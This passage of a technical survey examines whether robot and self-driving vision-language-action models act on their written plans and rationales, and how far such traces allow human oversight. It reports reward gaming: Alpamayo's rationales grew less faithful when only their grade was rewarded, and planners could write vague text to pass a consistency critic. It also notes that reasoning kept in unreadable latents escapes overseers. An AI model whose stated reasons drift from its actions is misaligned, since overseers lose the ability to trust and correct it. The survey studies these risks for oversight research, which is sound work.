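One argument is that some written reasoning will survive because hard tasks require it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument for language models, most of which are transformers. In a transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers, always from earlier ones to later ones. To reason further from a late result, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. A calculation with too many successive steps to fit in the layers must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory and which people can read by default.

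If a robot could not complete a dangerous task without writing out part of its reasoning, an overseer would have a chance to read that part. This argument does not apply to tasks the robot can do without written reasoning. Even on hard tasks, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, as the paper acknowledges.

The argument doesn't apply to most of the results above. A policy that completes 89% of LIBERO-90 without a trace doesn't need one for those tasks, and could probably do a harmful task of similar difficulty without one. Putting a phone in a drawer, for example, is no harder than putting a knife there. An overseer therefore learns less than it seems from a trace that contains nothing alarming. With reasoning dropout, engineers can test this by turning the trace off and seeing which tasks the robot still completes.

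One of Lu and colleagues' test tasks, Press Button, does depend on text. The robot has to press a button a certain number of times, and the camera image doesn't show how many presses the robot has made. TacitVLA keeps a written list of completed subtasks, which it reads before each new action. It succeeded 74.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the policy that had neither the list nor any training on traces. Among ten earlier policies, only WLA-0, which also keeps a written list, got above 8%.

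An overseer can rely on such a list more than on most traces, because later actions depend on it and a wrong count is likely to produce a wrong number of presses. TacitVLA adds each entry while the robot carries out that step, so the list can't give advance warning of the current movement, but a person could read it before the next one. The list also contains only what the robot needs to remember. A robot putting away six knives might have to record how many it had moved, but it wouldn't have to record that somebody's hand was on the table.

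The text is necessary here because the robot has no other place to keep the count. Latents can provide one. Both Fast-ThinkAct and the policy from Wu and colleagues produce latents in sequence and feed each back into the model before producing the next, which gives the model a working memory without words. A policy that also carried latents from one action to the next could, in principle, keep its count in them, in a form nobody could read.

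## DeepThinkVLA and SEAL: whether a robot's actions follow its written plan

To test whether a robot's movements follow its written plan, Trinh and colleagues changed the text that DeepThinkVLA wrote and recorded whether the robot's behaviour changed too. A system called SEAL instead leaves the plan unchanged and uses software to compare it with the predicted outcome of each movement before the robot carries it out.

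### How DeepThinkVLA learned to write a plan

DeepThinkVLA is a 2.9-billion-parameter policy based on π0-FAST. Before each action chunk, it writes a few sentences about the scene and the next step. Yin, Lin and colleagues trained it in two stages (*DeepThinkVLA*, 2025). The policy first learned to imitate LIBERO demonstrations, using 273,465 frames for which other models had written such text. It then practised in simulation, where it earned a reward for completing the task and a small extra reward for formatting its text correctly.

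The reward did not depend on whether the text was true or the arm did what the text described. Yin and colleagues expected this training to link the text to the actions anyway, because text that led to success would become more likely. But their method gives every word and action in a successful run the same credit, so it also reinforces sentences that had no effect on the arm.

DeepThinkVLA reports tests suggesting that its policy could manage without the written trace, though an unsuitable trace could disrupt it. Before the simulated practice, the policy's average success on LIBERO was 96.8% with its own trace and 96.5% with no trace. A random trace lowered the average to 85.1%, and success on LIBERO-Goal to 60.2%. An overseer therefore couldn't rely on deleting "pick up the knife" from such a robot's plan to stop it from picking up the knife.

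After the practice, the trace helped a little in one difficult test. When the researchers changed the limits on the simulated robot's joints, success fell by 24.4 percentage points with the trace and by 27.7 without it. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that practice had made the trace relevant to the actions, but the difference is only 3.3 points, so the trace still doesn't explain most of the robot's behaviour.

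### Correct and wrong object names

Trinh and colleagues tested the influence of the text more directly. On the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, they put either the correct object name or a wrong one in the instruction, and did the same in the trace. They ran each of the four combinations for 600 episodes, 60 per task. An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
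|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct, written by the policy | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object name | 76.5% |
| Wrong object name | Written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object name | Correct | 59.3% |

The last combination is the most informative because only the trace identifies the original task. The ten tasks share one scene, and the instruction names the wrong object. If the trace had not affected the arm's actions, success should have stayed near 11.5%.

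The wrong instruction, with the trace that followed from it, cost 97.3 − 11.5 = 85.8 points. Putting the correct trace back recovered 59.3 − 11.5 = 47.8 points, so the share recovered was

$$\frac{47.8}{85.8} \approx 56\%.$$

Every task improved, but by very different amounts. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting a wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10.0%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average improvement is wide, from about 32 to 64 points.

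Before running this combination, Trinh and colleagues wrote down a prediction that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, because they thought the trace, not the instruction, determined which object the policy used. The actual gap was 38.0 points, and they report that their prediction failed. Without the prediction, the gain of 47.8 points could easily have looked like evidence that the trace controls nearly everything.

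The cause of the remaining gap isn't clear. The policy may have followed the wrong instruction in some runs, or the disagreement between the two texts may have disrupted it. The researchers' software also put duplicate markers, which the policy doesn't normally see, around each inserted trace. The markers contain no object names, so they can't explain why the robot returned to the original task, but they may have changed how often it succeeded.

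The trace therefore influences the arm without fully controlling it. The second row of the table also suggests this. A wrong name in the trace lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, but the robot still completed the right task in about three-quarters of the runs. An overseer reading the trace in those runs would have seen the wrong object's name while the arm did what the user had asked.

Trinh and colleagues watched recordings of five such runs, all of the stove task. In three, the trace named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot handled the cream cheese and failed the task. Five runs are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, the average of 20.8 points understates the effect of naming an object within the robot's reach, such as a phone next to a knife.

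These results are partly encouraging for an overseer. People had already improved ECoT's success by correcting its reasoning, but DeepThinkVLA was tested with a correct trace and an instruction that contradicted it. If a robot misheard "knife" as "phone", correcting the trace would often help, though correcting the instruction as well would be safer. But anyone who can write to the trace can also misdirect the robot, so developers need to protect the trace as carefully as the instruction.

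### Scenes that give the task away

The trace matters most when only language can tell the robot what to do. In an earlier round of tests on all four parts of LIBERO, Trinh and colleagues measured how much a wrong object name in the trace reduced success:

| Part of LIBERO | How the tasks differ | Loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ten goals in one scene | 19.3 |
| Spatial | Same goal, different arrangement of two identical bowls | 6.2 |
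| Long | Ten tasks in nine scenes | 4.7 |
| Object | One task per scene | 3.2 |

The loss was smallest in LIBERO-Object, where Jiang and colleagues had also found that policies mostly ignored a changed instruction. A home kitchen is more like LIBERO-Goal, since the same counter might hold the objects for dozens of tasks. A factory where a robot does one job at each workstation is more like LIBERO-Object, and the robot's written plan may have little influence on its actions even if the plan is always correct.

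Object names also mattered more than the rest of the text. When the researchers shuffled the sentences or reversed direction words such as "left" and "right", average success changed by less than four points. A user couldn't rely on changing "left" to "right" in the trace to make the arm pass a person's hand on the other side.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* reports even weaker effects in the same policy. It introduces TRUST, a model for steering a trace toward correct statements. In one set of traces, TRUST raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%. In a separate test on 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, TRUST barely changed the robot's success rate, which went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new text changed the outcome of 145 episodes, 68 from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

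They then replaced the trace in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own trace, 87% with wrong objects in the trace, 89% with a corrected trace and 91% with no trace. For wrong objects, the 95% interval runs from a loss of five points to a gain of seven, which is hard to reconcile with the 20.8-point loss on LIBERO-Goal. The mix of tasks is a likely reason for the difference, because LIBERO-Plus varies all four parts of LIBERO, and in most of them the scene reveals the task. The two teams also edited the text differently.

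The gripper results are the least reassuring. About 81% of the traces included a plan to grasp or release something. During the chunk that followed, the gripper's fingers moved as planned in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the rest. Many of the cases with little or no movement may be consistent with the plan, since a robot can write "grasp the bowl" several chunks before its arm reaches the bowl, but this doesn't explain the opposite movements. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so an operator who read "release" and reached for the object could find the gripper tightening on it.

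### Plans that matter more, and less

*CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller policy, with 0.9 billion parameters, that depends far more on its text. The policy writes an ordered list of steps once, at the start of a task, then adds a short note on the current step before each chunk of actions. Replacing the list with an empty or contradictory one lowered the success rate by 40 to 45 percentage points.

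This arrangement suits an overseer quite well, because the whole list is fixed before the arm moves. But a drop in success shows only that the robot needs a suitable list, not that it would carry out whatever a person wrote there. Part of the drop could also come from giving the policy a kind of input it never saw in training.

At the other extreme, a plan can have almost no effect on the movement, even in a system designed around it. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 so that one part planned target positions for the arm and another produced the movement. Erasing a target changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did. The part that moved the arm also received the images and the instruction, so it had learned to work without using the target. After the researchers fed the target into every layer of that part and trained it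 not to take shortcuts, erasing the target lowered success on long tasks by 7.4 points.

Designers can thus increase a plan's influence on a robot's actions, but they have to test whether the actions depend on the plan, because an arrow from "plan" to "action" in a diagram is not evidence that they do.

### SEAL: trying out movements before choosing one

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem through the robot's movements. They trained a version of π0 to write a plan that lists all the steps, the steps it has finished, and the step it needs to do now. The policy writes new text only when it is ready for another step. Until then, it produces as many action chunks as the current step takes.

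On tasks demonstrated in the training data, the plans were correct 100% of the time. The robot still failed in about 8% of runs, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the plan called for picking up the soup, but the gripper took the cream cheese. A person reading the plan would have had no warning of the mistake.

Wu and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of "faithfulness". This is a narrow use of the word, since a robot could do exactly what it wrote for reasons it didn't write down. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that a model's words and actions must agree for it to be faithful, but that agreement isn't enough. This problem matters a great deal for driving models that explain their decisions.

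SEAL, the remedy Wu and colleagues propose, uses the different movements that π0 can generate from the same plan. After the policy writes its next step, SEAL generates ten candidate action sequences. It runs each in a separate copy of the simulator, because the policy chooses each chunk of actions based on the result of the previous one. A sequence ends when the policy is ready to write another step.

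GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, then judges whether each sequence achieves the step. Its input is the text of the step, an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted result. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes, without waiting for the others.

A little arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each candidate has an independent 30% chance of achieving the step. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

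$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

The judge has to recognise it, however. If it approves 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, the share of approved candidates that are good is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%.$$

With these numbers, a judge that is wrong one time in ten would let the robot make the wrong movement about a fifth of the time.

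### How much the check helped

The table compares three policies that Wu and colleagues trained on their largest set of demonstrations. Each task had 50 trials.

| Test | π0 without a plan | With a plan | With a plan and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
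| New camera position and background | 28% | 25% | 46% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

(Two figures, 91% for familiar tasks and 46% for the new camera position, are averages of the published results for single tasks. The paper prints them as 89% and 45%.)

SEAL helped in every test, and it helped most when conditions were least familiar. With the new camera position, writing a plan did not improve the success rate, but checking the result against the plan raised it by 21 points. On tasks with new combinations, such as putting the soup and the butter in a basket when training had paired them with other things, the check added 15 points, though the robot still failed nearly half the time.

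SEAL can only choose among movements that the policy proposes, so it can't help when none of them is right. When the researchers trained the policy on just ten tasks and tested it on two new combinations, it succeeded in 18% of runs without SEAL's check and 16% with it. One of the two tasks almost never worked.

All of these tests took place in simulation, which favoured SEAL because its predictions came from copies of the same simulator that ran the tests. They were therefore as accurate as possible. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the room, and either could miss a slippery handle or a person who had just walked in. Wu and colleagues suggest both options but did not try them.

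The judge, GPT-4o, was also sometimes wrong about whether the gripper was touching an object, and it was less accurate when one object hid another. Each answer took 7 to 10 seconds, but the delay over a whole run averaged 347 milliseconds per control step because one answer covers many steps and several requests ran at once. A simulated kitchen can pause while the judge answers, but in a real kitchen somebody might move a cup during the wait, and the approved movement would no longer fit the scene.

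The judge is given only the start and the result of a sequence, which also limits the errors it can catch. SEAL would probably reject a sequence that ends with the phone in the gripper when the plan is "pick up the knife", a goal error that someone reading the plan couldn't have seen. But if the blade passed through a person's hand on its way to the drawer, the last image could still show a knife in a drawer, and the judge could approve. The simulator has computed the whole path by then, so engineers could add a separate test for collisions, which SEAL as published doesn't include.

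SEAL also does not check whether the plan is good. If the policy writes "hand the knife to the person", SEAL looks for a movement that does exactly that, which makes the bad step more likely to succeed. A person or rule checker would have to reject the step first. That check is more useful with SEAL, because when a robot reliably does what it writes, whoever reads the plan can control which steps it takes.

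### Training the actions to match the text

Running ten simulations before each step takes a lot of computation, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, moved the comparison into training. They call the approach consequence-grounded alignment and their method CoRAct. At run time, the robot generates a single movement without a simulator or an outside judge.

CoRAct's trace is mostly numbers. One part describes how the gripper will move and turn and whether it will open or close. The other gives a waypoint, the place in the camera image where the gripper should end up. Software can compare both directly with an action, which would be much harder with a phrase such as "tidy the table".

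The model also learns to predict what the camera will show after an action. It makes this prediction without access to the trace, since otherwise it could simply draw the gripper at the stated waypoint. During training, it generates eight candidate chunks for each recorded scene and scores each one. Slightly simplified, the score for a chunk $A$ is

$$R(A) = -\sum_{k} \lambda_k \frac{\lVert M_k(A) - m_k \rVert}{\tau_k} \;+\; \lambda\, e^{-\lVert \hat{u} - u \rVert / \tau}.$$

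The first term penalises differences between the stated movement $m_k$ and the movement $M_k(A)$ in the chunk, where $k$ stands for position, rotation or gripper. The second rewards a small distance between the stated waypoint $u$ and the gripper's location $\hat{u}$ in the predicted image. The other symbols are constants that weight each part.

Zhang and colleagues use this score to train a small added network rather than retrain the whole policy. The network chooses the random noise from which the movement starts. SEAL draws noise ten times and keeps a movement that turns out well, while CoRAct learns which noise tends to lead to a movement that matches the text.

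The match improved considerably:

| Measure | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in position | 0.40 cm | 0.17 cm |
| Difference in rotation | 0.53° | 0.42° |
| Gripper does what the text states | 69.8% | 91.8% |
| Distance from the waypoint in the predicted image | 6.0 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

The gripper figure is probably the most useful to an operator, because DeepThinkVLA's gripper often did the opposite of what its text described. The waypoint figure is weaker evidence, because it compares the text with a predicted image instead of the position the gripper actually reached. Training also rewarded the quantities that the test measured, although the test used separate data.

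Success rose much less than agreement did. The success rate went from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. On a physical robot, CoRAct scored higher than π0.5 on three tasks, for example 56.6% against 33.3% at tidying a tabletop. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment, because π0.5 also lacked CoRAct's trace.

A better test for oversight is whether someone outside the policy can correct it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, rewrite the movement line when it was wrong. With these corrections, the success rate on a flower-insertion task was 52% without alignment and 66% with it. On a task with chemistry tubes, the rates were 40% and 52%. Alignment made the corrections more effective.

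But CoRAct ties the robot's actions to text that covers only the next short movement, which isn't the text a person would most like to edit. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and long plans to future work, so a robot trained this way might follow "move down and close the gripper" very precisely even though nothing in its training ensured that it followed "open the drawer first".

### A correct plan on the operator's screen

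Suppose a screen beside the robot lists "open the drawer" as finished and "pick up the knife" as the current step. The operator can tell that the policy has produced a sensible reading of the request and put the steps in a reasonable order. If the screen named the phone instead of the knife, the operator would have good reason to stop the robot. The stop might be unnecessary, as it would have been in many of the runs where DeepThinkVLA succeeded despite a wrong name in its trace, but it would delay the robot by only a few seconds.

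A correct line in the plan is a much weaker reason to let the robot continue, because the arm may still take the phone or carry the knife too close to a hand. How often the arm departs from the plan depends on the policy and the scene. An operator can't estimate that rate from how well the plan reads.

Before the robot goes into service, the developer can measure how closely its actions follow its written plan. This means changing the object named in the plan and deleting a step, then recording what the arm does in the room where it will work. If the arm carries on as before, editing the text probably won't prevent a dangerous step, so an operator who sees one on the screen should stop the motors.

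## Alpamayo: whether a driving model's stated reasons are its real ones

Alpamayo is a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA. The models write a short rationale and output a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow for about the next six seconds. At one construction site, the model wrote that the car was moving right to avoid the barriers. Like some lines of an ECoT trace, a rationale gives both an action and a reason for it, and that reason may not be the real one.

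Whether Alpamayo's rationales give its real reasons matters because engineers use them. NVIDIA recommends using the rationales to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or movement, and uses them in its safety validation. Suppose a car brakes late and its rationale names a red light, but the network was reacting to the car in front. An engineer who trusted the rationale would look for a fault in the model's traffic-light detection.

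Driving suits this kind of research because a car has few basic options. A program can tell from a trajectory whether the car will brake or change lanes, and compare that with the model's rationale. The tests are also easy to repeat, because anyone can download Alpamayo 1.5, the 10-billion-parameter version used in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), and run it in the AlpaSim driving simulator. Alpamayo 1.5's rationales draw on a fixed list of driving decisions. NVIDIA released the model in March 2026, according to its model page, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

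### How Alpamayo produces a rationale and a trajectory

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first reasoning model in the family. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a rationale, and then generates 64 pairs of numbers, ten for each second of driving. Each pair sets the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves. A separate network produces these numbers by flow matching, the method π0 uses. That network uses the images and recent motion as well as the rationale, so the car could brake for a pedestrian who isn't mentioned in the rationale.

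The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, 70 of which are spent writing 40 tokens of text. Nobody in the car could read the rationale before the car acted on it, so it is mostly used by programs and by engineers who examine a drive afterwards. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a smaller NVIDIA model that runs on the car's own computer and writes a rationale only when it needs one. This saves computation in routine driving, but if the model mistakes a dangerous situation for a routine one, there may be no rationale to examine.

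NVIDIA added rationales to 700,000 recorded driving clips to teach the model to give reasons. Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. Both first listed possible causes, such as a stopped car or a traffic light, using only the two seconds before the decision. They then used the next six seconds to identify what the driver did, and wrote a rationale linking that decision to the listed causes.

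This is better than asking a model to explain a whole recording, because the rationale can't cite something that hadn't happened yet. But the writers already knew the decision they were explaining, as Gemini did for ECoT. If a driver stops in a queue at a red light, NVIDIA's rules favour giving the stopped car ahead as the reason, rather than the light. The convention is sensible, but the driver may have stopped because of the light.

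Showing a model the car's true future path may also make its explanations worse. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compared rationales that the same model wrote for 100 scenes with and without seeing that path. Two annotators preferred the rationale written without it in 60.5% of their 200 judgments, and the one written with it in 24.0%.

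### Training the trajectory to match the rationale

A model that only imitates these examples sometimes produces a trajectory that contradicts its written reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but in its trajectory the car stopped halfway and never moved again. NVIDIA therefore trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers for each scene and learns to favour those with higher rewards.

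For one reward, a large reasoning model compared the rationale with the one in the training data and graded it from 0 to 5. Another reward measured whether the rationale was consistent with the trajectory. A program converted the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and searched the rationale for the intended behaviour. The reward was 1 if the movements matched the intended behaviour in both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the program couldn't identify the intention. A safety reward penalised dangerous trajectories.

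| Rewards | Rationale grade | Consistency | Average distance from the human driver's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Grade | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Grade and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Grade, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the judge's grade of its rationales, the grades rose but the rationales matched the car's movements less often. Anyone who read only the rationales would have thought the model had become more trustworthy.

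The consistency reward corrected this, but the model can earn it either by learning to drive as it wrote or by learning to write down what it was going to do anyway. Both would help a reader predict the car's behaviour, but someone could correct the car by correcting the text only in the first case. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the stated cause is the real one. "Slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" earn the same reward if the car slows down.

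### Functional and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the policy's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. Alpamayo's reasoning appears functional. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that in 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version that NVIDIA trained without rationales. But better driving doesn't show that the car acts on its stated reasons, as the ECoT-Lite results suggest.

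Foutter and colleagues compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, to see whether reasoning and driving improve together. For each of 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the checkpoints' rationales differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

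The later checkpoint often had a better trajectory than the earlier one even when its rationale was no better, and sometimes when its rationale was worse. There was some connection between the two, since steering improved most reliably when the rationale also improved. Foutter and colleagues call the connection weak and inconclusive.

An unchanged rationale isn't strong evidence of unfaithfulness, though. "Slowing for the curve" can describe many trajectories, so the car's path could improve by half a metre without requiring new words. The cases where the text got worse while the driving improved are harder to explain this way.

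On unaltered clips, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that the rationale alone correctly predicts in 84.3% of cases whether the car stops, but 36.9% of clips have a rationale that also occurs with the opposite outcome. Someone who needs to know whether the car will stop should therefore check the trajectory, which software can draw on a map or the camera image.

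### What a faithful chain of reasons would require

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness for a policy that writes three things before its trajectory: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane change left". If $o$ is what the car observes, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three pieces of text, and $a$ is the trajectory, a faithful policy has the form

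$$p(z_1, z_2, z_3, a \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3).$$

Each item depends only on the one before it. Overwriting any link must therefore change everything that follows from it. For the manoeuvre, this means

$$p(a \mid \text{do}(z_3 = z_3'),\, o) = p(a \mid z_3'),$$

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the manoeuvre to $z_3'$ instead of letting the policy choose it. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right even if the image suggests going straight.

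Foutter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. The policy's stated reasons for changing lanes are the tree, the clear next lane, and the dashed line between the lanes. If these are its real reasons, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is removed.

This is a useful test, but a policy that ignored its own text could also pass it. Its trajectory network can detect the tree in the image and could steer around it without using the text. To test whether the text affects the steering, an experimenter would have to delete the tree from the text but leave it in the image. Similar tests on DeepThinkVLA changed object names in its trace.

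A car that followed the definition literally would also be dangerous. If the description left out the tree, a perfectly faithful policy would stay in its lane and hit it. A trajectory network that also receives the image may avoid the tree anyway. It needs the image for ordinary driving too, because "lane change left" doesn't specify where the lane is. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the definition makes a strong assumption, and their planner still takes the image as an input when generating the trajectory. They use the chain mainly to check one link at a time.

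### Five checks on the chain

Overwriting text during training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues instead check whether pairs of items agree. The failure examples here are invented.

| Pair | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description calls the road clear, but a tree is lying across it |
| Scene description and justification | The justification mentions a pedestrian who isn't in the description |
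| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification argues for changing lanes, but the manoeuvre is "lane keeping" |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "stop", but the trajectory speeds up |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for braking, but the speed stays the same |

The last check matters because a justification might call for hard braking but be followed by a vague manoeuvre such as "speed adaptation", which a trajectory could satisfy by slowing only slightly.

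A chain passes only if all five pairs agree. With perfect judgments, every chain from a faithful policy would pass, because each item would follow from the one before it, so a failure is evidence against faithfulness. But an unfaithful policy can also pass. The network might determine a lane change while processing the image, then generate a description and a justification that fit it. The text would appear before the trajectory even though the lane change had already been determined. Foutter and colleagues therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

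### A critic that rewards consistency

To apply the checks during training, Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates the probability that each pair agrees. They trained it on 40,000 examples, some of them deliberately corrupted, for instance by swapping in a justification from another scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the examples. On a sample of 100 chains, its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check. For the second check, Gemini compared the justification with the camera image, although the check is defined as a comparison with the written scene description.

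Pinocchio's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its five probabilities:

$$r_{\text{faith}} = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent}).$$

As an invented example, suppose all five probabilities are 0.95, which gives a reward of about −0.26. If one falls to 0.05, the reward drops to about −3.20, so four good answers can't make up for one glaring contradiction. The reward for an accurate trajectory has the same weight, so this contradiction lowers the total reward as much as moving the trajectory an average of 2.9 metres further from the human driver's.

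Foutter and colleagues gave several planners the same starting point, trained them on American roads, and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini scored the consistency of the results.

| Training | Average trajectory error | Passed all five checks | Description fits image | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
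| Reward from a general judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Rewards for accuracy and from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The paper reports these results as improvements in faithfulness of 4% over the general judge and 18% over the reward for accuracy, though both figures are differences in percentage points. Pinocchio helped most where the text had to match the movement, and the planner's trajectories were only slightly less accurate. Nearly 40% of chains still failed at least one check.

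The general judge used NVIDIA's grading instructions for Alpamayo, but its planner didn't receive NVIDIA's separate consistency reward. That reward had greatly improved agreement in Alpamayo, so the 4-point gain doesn't show that Pinocchio would beat NVIDIA's full method. The general judge was also better than Pinocchio at making descriptions fit the image, one of the checks Pinocchio does worst on.

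The researchers also tested whether the planners reacted to unexpected dangers. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 camera images. Gemini then judged whether the text identified the hazard, whether the trajectory was a sensible response to it, and whether the text and trajectory were consistent.

| Model | Text | Trajectory | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
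| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained with the general judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained for accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but this amounts to about five scenes against three. The difference could easily be due to chance, and they treat the test only as evidence of the effect's direction.

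The Pinocchio planner's trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text fully identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted sensibly to something that its text omitted or described poorly. This is good for safety, but it means the text doesn't contain everything that influences the car. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. When the researchers added a cyclist to one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing down.

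### Learning to look consistent

A model trained against a critic may learn to earn high scores instead of learning what the critic is supposed to measure. NVIDIA's first experiment with rewards is direct evidence of this risk, since rewarding well-graded rationales made Alpamayo's text a worse guide to its movements. Pinocchio guards against that failure by comparing the text with the trajectory, but a model can still earn a high score in other ways.

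One way a planner could get a better score is to write vaguely, making fewer claims that anyone could test. Gemini's instructions are to count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about movement, so "Proceeding with appropriate caution" would pass whether the car braked or not. The reported percentages wouldn't distinguish a score raised this way from a real improvement.

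Gemini also labelled Pinocchio's training examples and scored the finished planners. If Gemini tends to miss some kind of contradiction, Pinocchio may learn to miss it too, and Gemini will score the result as an improvement. The comparison with human judgments doesn't rule this out, because people judged examples collected before the planners trained against Pinocchio. Having people score text from the finished planners would be a better test. NVIDIA faces a similar problem because it uses AlpaJudge, a model calibrated on human judgments, both to evaluate its newer driving model's rationales and to reward them.

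Engineers can find some false statements by sampling several rationales for the same scene and comparing them. *When Reasoning Helps Action* collected scenes in which a model's rationales contradicted each other, using six rationales per scene for Alpamayo 1.5. If three rationales describe a light as red and three describe it as green, some of them must be wrong. Agreement among all six would be weaker evidence that they are right, because the model could repeat the same mistake or convenient explanation.

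None of these checks shows whether the text controls the car. Foutter and colleagues tried one reward that came closer, favouring planners that assigned their own trajectory a higher probability after their own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. Only 43.9% of the resulting chains passed all five checks, hardly more than with the reward for accurate trajectories. But this score doesn't measure how much a planner depends on its text, and the researchers didn't compare how the finished planners responded when someone overwrote their text. Pinocchio's planner wrote the most consistent text, but it may not rely on its text the most.

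Road trials could offer a safe way to test whether Alpamayo's stated reasons are its real ones. The Swedish trucking company Einride plans to run the model in "shadow mode", in which it proposes trajectories but doesn't control the truck, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. A live road evaluation is due in the second half of 2027. Before then, engineers could replace "keep lane" with "stop" in the model's text and see whether the proposed trajectory changes.

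## π0.5, Gemini Robotics and Helix: separating the choice of step from the movement

In Alpamayo, the network that steers the car uses the camera images as well as the written rationale, so a reader can't tell how much the text affects the steering. A hierarchical policy, in which one part chooses the next step and another produces the movement, can reduce this uncertainty if the second part receives its task only as a readable step. Developers built most of these systems to handle long or complicated requests, and oversight was at most a side benefit. The systems also differ in what the first part passes to the second.

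| System | What the upper part passes down | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot and π0.5 | A short step in words | Yes |
| π0.7 | A step in words, a picture of the desired result, and the desired quality and speed | Yes |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | A request to the VLA, written as text | Yes |
| Helix | A latent vector | No |
| GR00T N1 | The upper network's internal activity | No |

### Hi Robot: a command in place of the user's request

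*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) places a second vision-language model above π0. This upper model receives the camera images and the user's request, which can be as complex as making a vegetarian sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. It writes a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". π0 then receives the images, the joint readings and the command, but not the request. The upper model writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user says something.

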